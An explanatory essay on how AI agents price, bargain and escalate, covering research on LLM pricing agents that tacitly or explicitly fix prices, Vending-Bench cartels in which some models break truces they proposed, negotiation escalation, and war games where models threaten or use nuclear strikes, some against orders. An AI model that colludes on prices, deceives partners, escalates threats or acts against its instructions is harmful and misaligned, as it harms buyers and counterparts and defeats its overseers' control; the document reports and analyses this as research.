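Suppose two firms share 1,000 customers, each of whom costs $40 a month to serve and chooses the cheaper firm. If both charge $60, each firm has 500 customers and earns $10,000 a month. If one cuts its price to $59, it gets all 1,000 customers and earns $19,000 that month. But if the other then cuts its price to $40 permanently, neither makes any more profit. With a discount factor of 0.9 per month, earning $10,000 every month is worth $100,000 today, far more than the $19,000 from cutting the price. The price cut is more profitable only if the discount factor is below about 0.47.

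Competing firms' agents can keep prices high without discussing it. Each only has to see the other's prices and expect that cutting its own would start a price war. The patience that helps an agent bargain also helps it to keep prices high.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports early experiments in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. After each round, the agents saw both prices and their own sales and profits, and they could leave notes for themselves. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of cooperating. They could not exchange messages and were not told that the competitor was software.

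Each unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents' prices averaged 1.69 at the end when their prompt mentioned that undercutting usually increases sales. Prices were higher, and sometimes exceeded 1.92, when the prompt instead repeated the importance of profit.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether agents were keeping prices high to avoid a price war. They returned simulations to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. The new price was substantially higher. When they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the prompt that stressed profit, prices averaged 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level.

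A firm may still have a reason to compete harder. When one agent had the prompt about undercutting and the other had the prompt about profit, both charged more than 1.47, but the agent with the undercutting prompt earned more.

Real markets are also less uniform than these experiments. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested different combinations of sellers, mostly using the DeepSeek-R1 model:

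| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and an older learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

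High prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience or data. An agent focused on immediate profit has more reason to undercut, and one that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a price cut. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices further, so customers can't rely on a few extra competitors to protect them.

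The wording of an instruction also matters. Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, which should have made collusion harder, but the average price stayed at 1.69. Keppo and colleagues varied the period over which agents had to maximise profit, which did change prices.

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several products did this without being told to.

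### When rival agents can talk

If competing agents can exchange messages, they may explicitly agree to fix prices rather than collude tacitly. In the simulated auctions of *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, every model tested used a message channel to agree on minimum prices.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a longer simulation run by the AI-testing company Andon Labs, several models operate vending machines at the same location and try to make as much money as possible. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.8, still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in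 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

In a later round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times (2026). All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes.

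Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed price floors, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

When Sol broke the agreement, the other sellers lost their protection, but anyone buying a drink paid a cent less. Cooperation between sellers' agents can be expensive for buyers. If the two broadband firms' agents keep the price at $60, the customer's agent will get two polite offers, and the customer will pay $20 a month more than she would if the firms competed.

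## Escalation within one exchange

An exchange escalates when each side responds to the other's last move by raising its own demands, pressure or spending. If an agent would have made the same threat to a calm counterpart, the two sides are not escalating, however unpleasant the exchange is.

Here are four versions of the $120 call:

| What happens | What rises | Is it escalation? |
|---|---|---|
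| The firm's agent refuses to go above $30. The customer's agent asks for $100, then $80, then hangs up. | Nothing | No, this is hard bargaining |
| Both agents politely repeat their positions and neither ends the call. | Only the length of the call | No, this is deadlock |
| The customer's agent threatens a complaint to the regulator. The firm's agent replies that if her bank reverses the payment, a debt collector will pursue her for the $120. The customer's agent then threatens to sue. | Pressure from both sides | Yes |
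| The customer's agent asks, then demands, then threatens. The firm's agent repeats its $30 offer each time. | Pressure from one side | No, the firm's agent isn't responding in kind |

The polite loop costs more the longer it lasts, but neither agent's messages make the other spend faster or ask for more.

In *Social Conflict*, Pruitt (2007) defines escalation more broadly, as a party's move to heavier tactics than before, such as from angry statements to threats. He would therefore count the last call as one-sided escalation. The narrower definition matches what he calls a conflict spiral, in which each side escalates in response to the other. The difference affects the remedy, because the customer can stop one-sided pressure by changing her own agent's mandate, but either side can restart a spiral.

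Two agents can enter a spiral of threats even if each may make threats only in response to threats. Suppose the firm's agent mentions that unpaid balances go to a debt collector, and the customer's agent takes this as a threat and answers with one. Both agents can then keep raising the pressure while following their instructions. Pruitt observes that people in a spiral often see the other side as the aggressor and themselves as defending. The two agents would probably each describe the other as the aggressor in their summaries of this call.

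Whether a spiral dies down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Pruitt and Nowak (2014), in *Attractor landscapes and reaction functions in escalation and de-escalation*, discuss models based on reaction functions, which relate the pressure a party applies to the pressure it receives. An exchange calms down if both agents respond with a little less pressure than they received, but grows until something stops it if both respond with a little more. A reaction function can also be S-shaped, with almost no response to small provocations and a strong response to larger ones. Two agents with such functions might ignore a curt remark but exchange increasingly severe threats after a serious provocation.

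### The war of attrition

A call can also become very expensive without either side raising anything. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) analyses contests in which two animals display at each other until one gives up. The one that stays longer wins, and both lose the time they spend. Economists now use this model, the war of attrition, for price wars and other disputes.

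To apply it to the cancellation fee, suppose the call lasts until one agent gives in, and the other side then gets the whole $120. Each side pays $1 per minute of the call. Unlike the players in Rubinstein's model, the agents can't propose a split.

Neither agent can do well with a predictable quitting time. If the firm's agent knew that its counterpart always gave up after 30 minutes, it would stay for 31. So in the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each agent quits at random. Let q be the chance that the counterpart quits in the next minute. Staying for that minute costs $1 and brings an expected gain of 120q dollars. If 120q were more than 1, the agent would certainly stay, and if it were less, the agent would quit at once. It is willing to do either only if

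q = cost per minute / prize = 1/120

The same applies to the other agent, so the chance that one of them quits in a given minute is about 2/120, or 1/60, and the call lasts 60 minutes on average. The two sides together pay $2 a minute, which makes their expected total cost $120, equal to the entire prize. Each side wins half the time, so on average it receives $60 and spends $60 on the call, and gains nothing compared with giving in immediately.

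Half of these calls end within 42 minutes, but one in twenty lasts more than three hours and costs over $360. The time already spent doesn't affect how long a call will continue. After an hour, the agents face the same choice as at the start, and the call will last another hour on average.

If waiting instead costs each side one cent a minute, each side's chance of quitting in a given minute falls to 0.01/120, or one in 12,000. The average call then lasts 6,000 minutes, just over four days, and the expected total cost is 6,000 × 2 cents = $120. Cheaper agents therefore prolong the fight without reducing its expected total cost. *War of attrition with implicit time cost* points out that if waiting cost nothing, waiting forever would be an equilibrium.

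This result depends on both sides becoming more persistent as waiting gets cheaper. If one agent always gives up after 20 minutes, whatever waiting costs, then cutting that cost from $1 to one cent reduces the total cost of the call from $40 to 40 cents. Commercial mandates don't require agents to quit at random at a calculated rate, so the $120 is better read as a warning about what carefully tuned agents could waste than as a forecast.

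The stakes are also smaller if the side that gives in still gets something. In the original fee dispute, if the customer's agent insists on $90 and the firm's agent on $40, only the $50 surplus is at stake. At $1 a minute for each side, the call lasts 25 minutes on average and costs the two sides the whole $50 between them.

Private information changes the amount wasted. Suppose the value of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $120 for each side, and neither knows the other's value. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) derives an equilibrium for such cases in which each agent quits at a set time that depends on how much its side values winning. If the call costs each side $1 a minute, an agent whose side values winning at $60 leaves after 23 minutes, and one whose side values it at $90 leaves after 76. The side with more at stake always wins, and the average call costs the two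 sides $40 in total. But *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) finds that private information on both sides generally allows infinitely many other equilibria, including some in which one side is much more aggressive than the other.

### Which side gives in?

A war of attrition can also end immediately. If the firm's agent is sure that its counterpart will never quit, it should give in at once, and the same holds for the counterpart. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) found in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* that typical applications have an equilibrium in which one side gives in at once. But each side wants the other to give in.

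Maynard Smith showed that any difference both sides can see could settle a contest, even if it has nothing to do with strength. Suppose everyone expects the party that placed the call to give way. The caller's agent then gains nothing by fighting, because its counterpart will stay longer than the prize is worth. The convention would work just as well if everyone expected the party that received the call to give way.

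In the equilibrium with random quitting, the side with lower waiting costs usually loses. Suppose waiting costs the customer one cent a minute and the firm $1. The customer's agent has to quit at a rate of 1/120 a minute to keep the firm's agent willing to wait, while the firm's agent has to quit at a rate of only 1/12,000 a minute to keep the customer's agent willing to wait. The customer's agent therefore gives in first 99% of the time.

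Levin calls a similar result strange and says it disappears if each player has a small chance of being a type that never quits. If that chance is 1% on each side, a firm whose costs are twice the customer's gives in immediately about 90% of the time. If its costs are a hundred times the customer's, it does so about 99% of the time.

An agent with no stopping rule is such a type, so this version may suit software better than people. When two of these agents meet, the call never ends. This happens in one call out of 10,000 if 1% of the agents on each side never quit, and in one out of 100 if 10% never quit.

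### The dollar auction

In the dollar auction, an auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the losing bidder also has to pay. Shubik (1971) presented this as a paradox of escalation in *The Dollar Auction game*. Each side has to outspend the other, so every move calls for a larger one, whereas in a war of attrition each side's costs rise at a steady rate. According to Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), Shubik recommended playing the game at a party with a large crowd, when few guests stop to calculate.

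Suppose an adjudicator awards the $120 fee to whichever side submits more evidence, in packets that cost $10 each. The firm has spent $120 and the customer $110. If the customer's agent stops, she loses $110. If it buys two more packets and wins, she spends $130 to get $120 and loses only $10, so it buys them. The firm's agent now faces the same choice. If it stops, the firm loses $120. If it buys two more packets and wins, the firm loses only $20.

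Bidders who ignore sunk costs can still escalate in this way, though people often explain such behaviour by the sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of continuing because one has already spent so much. The $110 is gone whatever the customer's agent does, so the agent only has to decide whether to pay another $20 for a chance at $120. That is worthwhile whenever the chance that the firm will stop is better than one in six. Each raise makes sense by itself, even after the two sides have together spent more than the prize.

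*Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) shows how two rational bidders could behave once they are in a bidding war. In one equilibrium, the bidder who is behind raises with probability 1 − 2δ/v, where δ is the bid increment and v is the value of the prize. With $10 increments and a $120 prize, that probability is 5/6. If one bidder has spent $20 and the other $10, on average they make five more raises and spend another $100 between them. In about 13% of such cases, the winner spends more than $120 in total.

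Ødegaard and Zheng also proved that average total spending can't exceed the value of the prize in any equilibrium, counting auctions that end after the opening bid. In one equilibrium, nobody answers the opening bid because everyone expects a second bid to start a ruinous bidding war. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the escalation seen in classrooms may come from players failing to coordinate on an equilibrium with low spending, rather than from irrationality. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) argues that never bidding is not an equilibrium when the auction has no limit, so escalating can be rational.

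People do get caught in this trap. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), 1,395 people played 30 rounds of a similar auction for a prize of 100 points. Half the pairs had an average closing price of 50 points or less, but 14.2% averaged more than the prize. The trap explains only part of the bidding, because just over half of what the typical participant added to the price came from raising their own bid while already ahead. Participants also couldn't lose real money, which probably made them bolder.

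Some of these participants faced AI agents, which were small neural networks trained on earlier games, not language models. Both players finished with a profit in 14.9% of pairs of people but only 5.1% of pairs with an agent. Two people sometimes reached an unspoken truce and took turns winning at low prices. The agents' training games contained few such truces. The typical price rose by 6.7 points when participants read that their opponent was or might be human, and fell by 8.8 points when they read that it might be an AI trained to play optimally.

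These results provide little evidence about language-model agents. As of May 2026, no published study had compared such models with people in auctions where losers also pay, according to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026).

### Chicken and visible commitment

The exchange of threats over the regulator and the debt collector resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst result for both.

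In this version of the fee dispute, each agent either backs down or stands firm. The first number in each cell is the customer's gain and the second is the firm's, both compared with taking the dispute to the bank. If both stand firm, they carry out their threats.

| | Firm's agent backs down | Firm's agent stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's agent backs down | $25, $25 | $5, $45 |
| Customer's agent stands firm | $45, $5 | −$55, −$55 |

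Each agent wants to stand firm only if the other backs down. If neither knows what the other will do, each can stand firm a quarter of the time. Each side then gains $20 on average, but in one call in 16 both agents carry out their threats.

In a game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it. Similarly, if the firm's agent can prove that it can't back down, the customer's agent should take the $5. Announcing this isn't enough, because, as Maynard Smith noted, if contestants could win by announcing how long they would persist, they would all announce that they would go on forever.

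An agent can also back a threat with action. It might schedule a complaint to the regulator for five o'clock and give up its power to cancel it unless the refund arrives. If the firm's agent can check this, the threat is much more convincing than a spoken one. But the firm's agent may have scheduled a referral to the debt collector seconds earlier. Two fast agents can both commit before either has read the other's message, like Schelling's negotiators who bargain by letter.

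### What agents change

The war of attrition model assumes that each minute of holding out is as burdensome as the last. People get tired and hungry and have other commitments, so they become more likely to quit as a call goes on. Agents don't tire, so they fit the model more closely. The fit isn't perfect, because a language model has to process a longer record at each step, which makes later steps more expensive.

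Embarrassment also restrains people. Pruitt, Parker and Mikolic (1997), in *Escalation as a Reaction to Persistent Annoyance*, found that fewer people used the more escalated tactics, and that people seldom skipped a step on the way to their most escalated one. An AI agent feels no reluctance to threaten a stranger, so only its training and mandate keep it from answering a first refusal with a threat to sue. Within its first five minutes, the agent that tried to lower a Business Insider reporter's internet bill repeatedly threatened to cancel.

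A low cost of waiting makes the biggest difference when only one side has it. A call handler might cost a firm $1 a minute while the customer's agent costs a cent. If the agent might never give up, the firm would often do best to concede immediately. The firm can remove this disadvantage by using its own agent, but both sides may then be able to wait for days.

Agents exchanging text messages can finish a very long contest in a short time. If each exchange costs each side a cent and takes two seconds, the 6,000 exchanges expected in the war over $120 take three hours and 20 minutes. A spiral of threats could finish in under a minute. Pruitt writes that most escalation between people subsides fairly quickly. But a couple arguing about money can stop and apologise before either calls a lawyer, while two agents might send the complaint and the debt referral before either principal looks at a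 screen.

A person can usually make only one call at a time, but if the firm's agent stalls, the customer's agent can open nine more calls about the same fee. The firm may respond by adding agents or blocking her number, and her agent may then call from new numbers. Spending can escalate this way even if every call is polite.

### Can agents avoid the trap?

A principal can give an agent a strict limit, tell it to disregard past spending, and have it calculate a fair settlement before the exchange begins. An agent might follow such instructions more reliably than an angry customer would.

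A time limit caps the cost. If the customer's agent has to hang up after ten minutes at $1 a minute, she can't lose more than $10 on the call. But Levin explains that in the war of attrition, a player who is known to quit at a certain time is sure to lose and would do better to quit at the start. In the fee dispute, however, the customer takes the case to her bank after her agent hangs up, which costs the firm an expected $90. A firm's agent that knows about the ten-minute limit therefore has a reason to make a decent offer before time runs out.

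Known spending limits can also prevent a dollar auction from escalating. Ødegaard and Zheng cite work by Barry O'Neill and Wolfgang Leininger in which all bidders have the same budget. The bidders can reason backwards from the last affordable bid to see who would win, so they have no reason to keep raising. This works only if each side knows the other's budget, which neither customers nor firms normally reveal.

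The evidence that agents ignore sunk costs is mixed. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini chose one of two company divisions to invest in, then later divided $20 million between them. It gave the division it had first chosen an average of $14.4 million if that division had done well, but only $4.7 million if the division had done badly. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) likewise found no sunk-cost effect in an open-weight OpenAI model, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. But when two agents decided together as equals in the study by Barkett and colleagues, the agents kept backing the failing division in 99.2% of cases.

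Newer models can also persist with a failing approach. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents a research task and a record of ten steps that had made no progress. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a better approach after this record than after a neutral one of the same length. The drop was 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next. Describing the work as the agent's own made no detectable difference, so an agent's commitment to its past decisions doesn't explain the effect. A long transcript of failed demands might similarly lead a customer's agent to keep making them. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that GPT-5 stuck to outdated goals even more than people did.

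An agent that completely ignored sunk costs could still keep bidding in a dollar auction, because the reason to bid the next $20 doesn't depend on them.

An immediate settlement would avoid escalation. In the war over $120, an even split at the start gives each side $60, while fighting gives each an average of nothing. Maynard Smith remarked that rational players would agree to toss a coin, with the loser leaving at once. But an agent that lost the toss could do better by staying on the line, so the two sides need a way to make the result binding. They also have to agree on what counts as fair. If the firm's agent knows that its counterpart will accept almost any split to avoid a long call, it can offer $20 and threaten to stay on the line all week.

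## How language-model agents escalate in experiments

In experiments, agents have raised their demands under pressure, but few of these experiments involve anything like a refund. One of the closest is a negotiation over road space in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026). One agent bargained for driverless cars and another for cars with human drivers. Both ran on Gemma3-12B, a small Google model.

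In each round, each agent wrote down a private target, then announced its claim to a share of the road, along with a message. The agents had a deal once their claims added up to no more than the whole road. If they had no deal after five rounds, each side received a share proportional to its traffic. Each round of delay reduced the value of any division by 10%, so two sides that never reached a deal lost about a third of the road's value.

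Zhou and colleagues told aggressive agents to get as much of the road as possible, even at the other side's expense, and fair agents to find a division that was fair to both. They also varied the traffic levels and whether the agents received background knowledge about traffic. Of the 1,080 negotiations they ran, 750 ended in a deal and 330 did not.

| Instructions | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
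|---|---|
| Both agents aggressive | 31% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 63% |
| Only the driverless cars' agent fair | 85% |
| Both agents fair | 99.6% |

Because the researchers assigned the instructions, these figures are good evidence that a mandate affects whether two agents agree. Instructing just one agent to be fair at least doubled the agreement rate. The gap between the two middle rows is harder to interpret because the aggressive agent's prompt was slightly harsher in the second row, allowing it to pursue its goal "even if this harms" the other side.

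### Pressure followed by higher demands

Zhou and colleagues also looked for a pattern they call conflict escalation, in which one agent presses the other to change its position, or dismisses its argument, and the other responds by claiming more than before. This happened at least once in each of the 330 negotiations that broke down, but in only 20 of the 750 that ended in a deal (2.7%).

Much of the contrast follows from the rules, because a higher demand always moves the two sides away from a deal, whatever provoked it. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence that escalation destroys deals than it looks. Suppose the two agents in the fee dispute were dividing the $120 under these rules. The customer's agent claims $80 and the firm's agent wants to keep $70, so their claims exceed the money by $30. If the customer's agent raises its claim to $90, the gap grows to $40.

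Timing also exaggerates the contrast. An agent can't raise a claim before it has made one, so the pattern can't occur in the first round. Breakdowns always lasted five rounds, which gave the agents eight chances to show it. Breakdowns account for 3,300 of the 4,958 turns across all negotiations, so the agents must have made at least 671 of the 750 deals in the first round, before they had any chance to show the pattern. At most 79 deals took longer, and 20 of those contained it. So among negotiations that continued past the first round, the pattern occurred in every breakdown and in at least a quarter of the deals.

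Aggressive instructions could also cause both the pressure and the higher demands, without either causing the other. A better test would replace the hostile message with a neutral one and replay the negotiation from there, much as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents' notes. Zhou and colleagues did not run such a test, and they describe their result as an association.

Agents could sound combative while lowering their claims, so their words were a poor guide to whether they would reach a deal. When one agent pressed, the other pressed back 43% of the time in negotiations that ended in a deal and 42% of the time in those that failed. But after being pressed, agents lowered their claims 52% of the time in the successful negotiations and only 24% of the time in the failed ones.

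In one negotiation that broke down, the two sides' claims added up to 105% of the road in the first round, then 113%, 115%, 130% and finally 142%, while the messages moved from explanations to a threat. Threats were rare in the experiment as a whole, so it provides little evidence about how agents respond to them. Gemma3-12B also classified the messages it had written, and another judge might have classified them differently.

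### Disputes between agents and between people

A dispute over a basketball shirt is much closer to the cancellation fee case. A buyer has paid $75 for what he believed was a Kobe Bryant shirt for his sick nephew. The seller insists the advertisement never promised one. Each has posted a nasty review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the reviews and who should apologise.

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 conversations between people with conversations between agents. Each of four models played both sides in 250 conversations. The agents had private priorities and a range of personalities chosen to match those of the human participants. A separate classifier rated the anger in each message from 0 to 1.

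| Who played both sides | Average rounds | Ended in a walk-away | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 13% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 18% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 0.65 |

All four models negotiated for longer than people did and used angrier language. But the angriest model almost never walked away, while more than half of Gemini 2.0 Flash's disputes ended without a settlement. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but these results suggest that angry language from an agent may be a weaker sign that talks will fail than angry language from a person.

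In one conversation between two Claude agents, the first messages scored above 0.9 for anger, and the seller's agent complained that the buyer had called it a liar and a crook. Nine messages later, the buyer's agent accepted an apology and the removal of both reviews. It also gave up the refund, because this buyer cared most about his reputation. The same settlement would not satisfy a buyer who mainly wanted the $120 back.

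The scenario supplied the insults, so some of the anger came from the setup. The classifier may also have misclassified formal complaints as rage. It gave an anger score of 0.89 to a message in which the buyer's agent asked for an apology and the removal of a harmful review. Kwon and colleagues did not measure whether one agent's threat led to another's, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often the agents entered a spiral of threats.

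### A composed reply

Conversations between people provide better evidence of a spiral. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,025 disputes over the same shirt. The speakers were all people, recruited online and paid partly according to the result. AI models, mainly GPT-4o, only rated the emotion in the messages.

Buyers usually began angrier than sellers, whether or not they later settled. In disputes that didn't settle, sellers answered anger with anger and both sides grew angrier, while in disputes that did, sellers stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded. The sellers who settled also tended to express more compassion at the start, and buyers responded with compassion too.

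One failed conversation began with an ordinary request for a refund on a $75 purchase. The seller offered $50 if the buyer returned the shirt, and the buyer mentioned a screenshot of the advertisement. The seller called this a lie and threatened to update the bad review. Each side then responded to the other with a more serious threat. The buyer threatened to publish the screenshot, the seller to report the buyer for fraud, and the buyer to go to the Attorney General. The seller then walked away.

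Overall, 19% of the disputes ended without a settlement. The figure was 33% in the quarter of conversations where participants reported the most frustration, and 6% in the quarter where they reported the least. In an earlier set of negotiations over campsite supplies, where the two sides had no grievance against each other, only 3% failed.

Rakshit and colleagues did not tell any sellers to stay calm, so they can't show that calmness caused the settlements. A seller finds it easier to be kind to a reasonable buyer. Still, the results fit earlier research on conflict between people, and a firm risks little by telling its agent to stay polite when a caller is rude.

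A person's anger may subside when somebody listens, but it is less clear that politeness would calm a customer's agent, which may be making threats only because its mandate calls for persistence. In the negotiations that broke down in Zhou and colleagues' study, agents most often responded to an acknowledgement of their concerns with pressure (49% of cases). In the negotiations that ended in a deal, they most often responded with another acknowledgement (40%). Firms that adopt a courteous tone may therefore also need to offer a settlement worth accepting.

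### Simulated nuclear crises

The most dramatic escalation between agents has occurred in simulated wars. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

On every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could be different. They chose from a list of 30 options based on the escalation ladder of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who described conflict as a series of rungs from protest to all-out war. Payne gave each option a number, but the models saw only the descriptions. Some of the rungs were:

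| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| −5 | Make a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 40 | Hold large military exercises |
| 100 | Fight an all-out conventional war |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Use a tactical nuclear weapon on a military target |
| 850 | Threaten major cities with nuclear attack |
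| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models knew that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in the games without a deadline and 900 in the games with one. Against other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Claude Sonnet 4's median peak was around 850 in both kinds of game.

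In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On turn 19 of 20, it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as controlled and strictly limited. Gemini had just predicted a purely conventional attack, because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced.

### Was it the deadline?

Payne's games with deadlines told different stories from the open-ended ones, so they can't isolate the effect of time. The open-ended games were about alliances and changes in the balance of power. The games with deadlines included one in which the side that struck first would probably survive, and another in which defeat meant the destruction of the government. In a third, whoever controlled more territory on turn 15 would win an entire mineral concession. Payne acknowledges the problem but thinks time pressure is the likelier explanation, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.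 Running the same story with and without a deadline would test this directly.

Chance also made GPT-5.2 look more extreme. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game sometimes replaced it with a higher one to imitate an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached 1000, it had chosen a lower action, 950 in one game and 725 in the other. Undoing those two accidents lowers its median peak in games with deadlines from 900 to about 790. That is still far above 175, but each median comes from only a few games.

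The rules also encouraged escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more forceful action gained territory, and a bigger gap between the two actions meant a bigger gain. A large enough lead won the game. Concessions would normally have cost a model territory, which helps explain why none of the models ever chose one of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when they were losing. Models chose to return to the starting position 45 times, about 7% of all actions, and otherwise de-escalated only by attacking less.

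Threats and attacks rarely made the other side retreat. The opponent backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. This gives reason to doubt that one agent's threats will make another back down, although the experiment's rules punished backing down.

The outcome also depended on which models were playing. In a scenario about keeping allies loyal, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached 850, and their game ended in 16 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so part of the difference could be luck. Still, it would be unwise to judge an agent's restraint only by how it behaves with copies of itself.

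### Other war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports earlier experiments than Payne's. In each simulation, eight agents ran fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the agents could send messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All eight used the same model, and the researchers tested five models across the simulations. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

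All five models escalated, often suddenly. Countries tended to build up their arms in response to each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive, according to the researchers' policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). It was the only model that developers had not trained with human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harm, and the researchers take its aggression as a sign of how much such training matters. But GPT-4-Base also received a shorter prompt without the history of past actions, which may account for some of the difference.

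These models are now very old. But according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), Xu and colleagues reported similar behaviour in 2025 in 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Stronger reasoning did not prevent this behaviour, and some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders.

However, a short instruction can greatly reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. When they asked each agent to write down ideas for de-escalation before it acted, the average score fell by 57%. Asking it to think about balancing its goals against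 the risks reduced the score by 28%. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

Nuclear attacks also fell from about six in ten simulations with the original prompt to none in ten with the de-escalation prompt. Tension still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten runs per prompt are limited evidence for that. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, which matters because an agent can avoid escalation by conceding, as a customer's agent would if it accepted the firm's first offer.

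Models are not very consistent in the advice they give. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to advise a country in 76 crises, each with five possible responses. Two of the responses were threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them. The models chose one of these two between 8% and 23% of the time, while picking at random would give 40%. But when the researchers asked exactly the same question five times, they got the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions.

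Adding a sentence stating that the country's survival was at stake, followed by one that raised a nuclear strike as an option, increased the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models. Payne's deadlines may have worked partly through similar language about survival. This test had no opponent, so it measures a model's first inclination and can't produce an escalation spiral. For a firm, the practical lesson is to run the same hostile call many times before trusting an agent with it.

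### From war to refunds

Either side of a fee dispute can end the call and let the bank decide. The models in these war games had no comparable exit, and Payne's leaders could only fight on or give ground. A fee dispute also has far smaller stakes, and the available moves are usually milder. For example, a firm's agent may be able to offer a credit or transfer the call but not refer a debt to a collector, even if it threatens to.

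Models may also treat a war game as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues note that some of them then recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Treating the scenario as a game can't explain all the escalation, though, since Rivera and colleagues never told their models that the countries were simulated.

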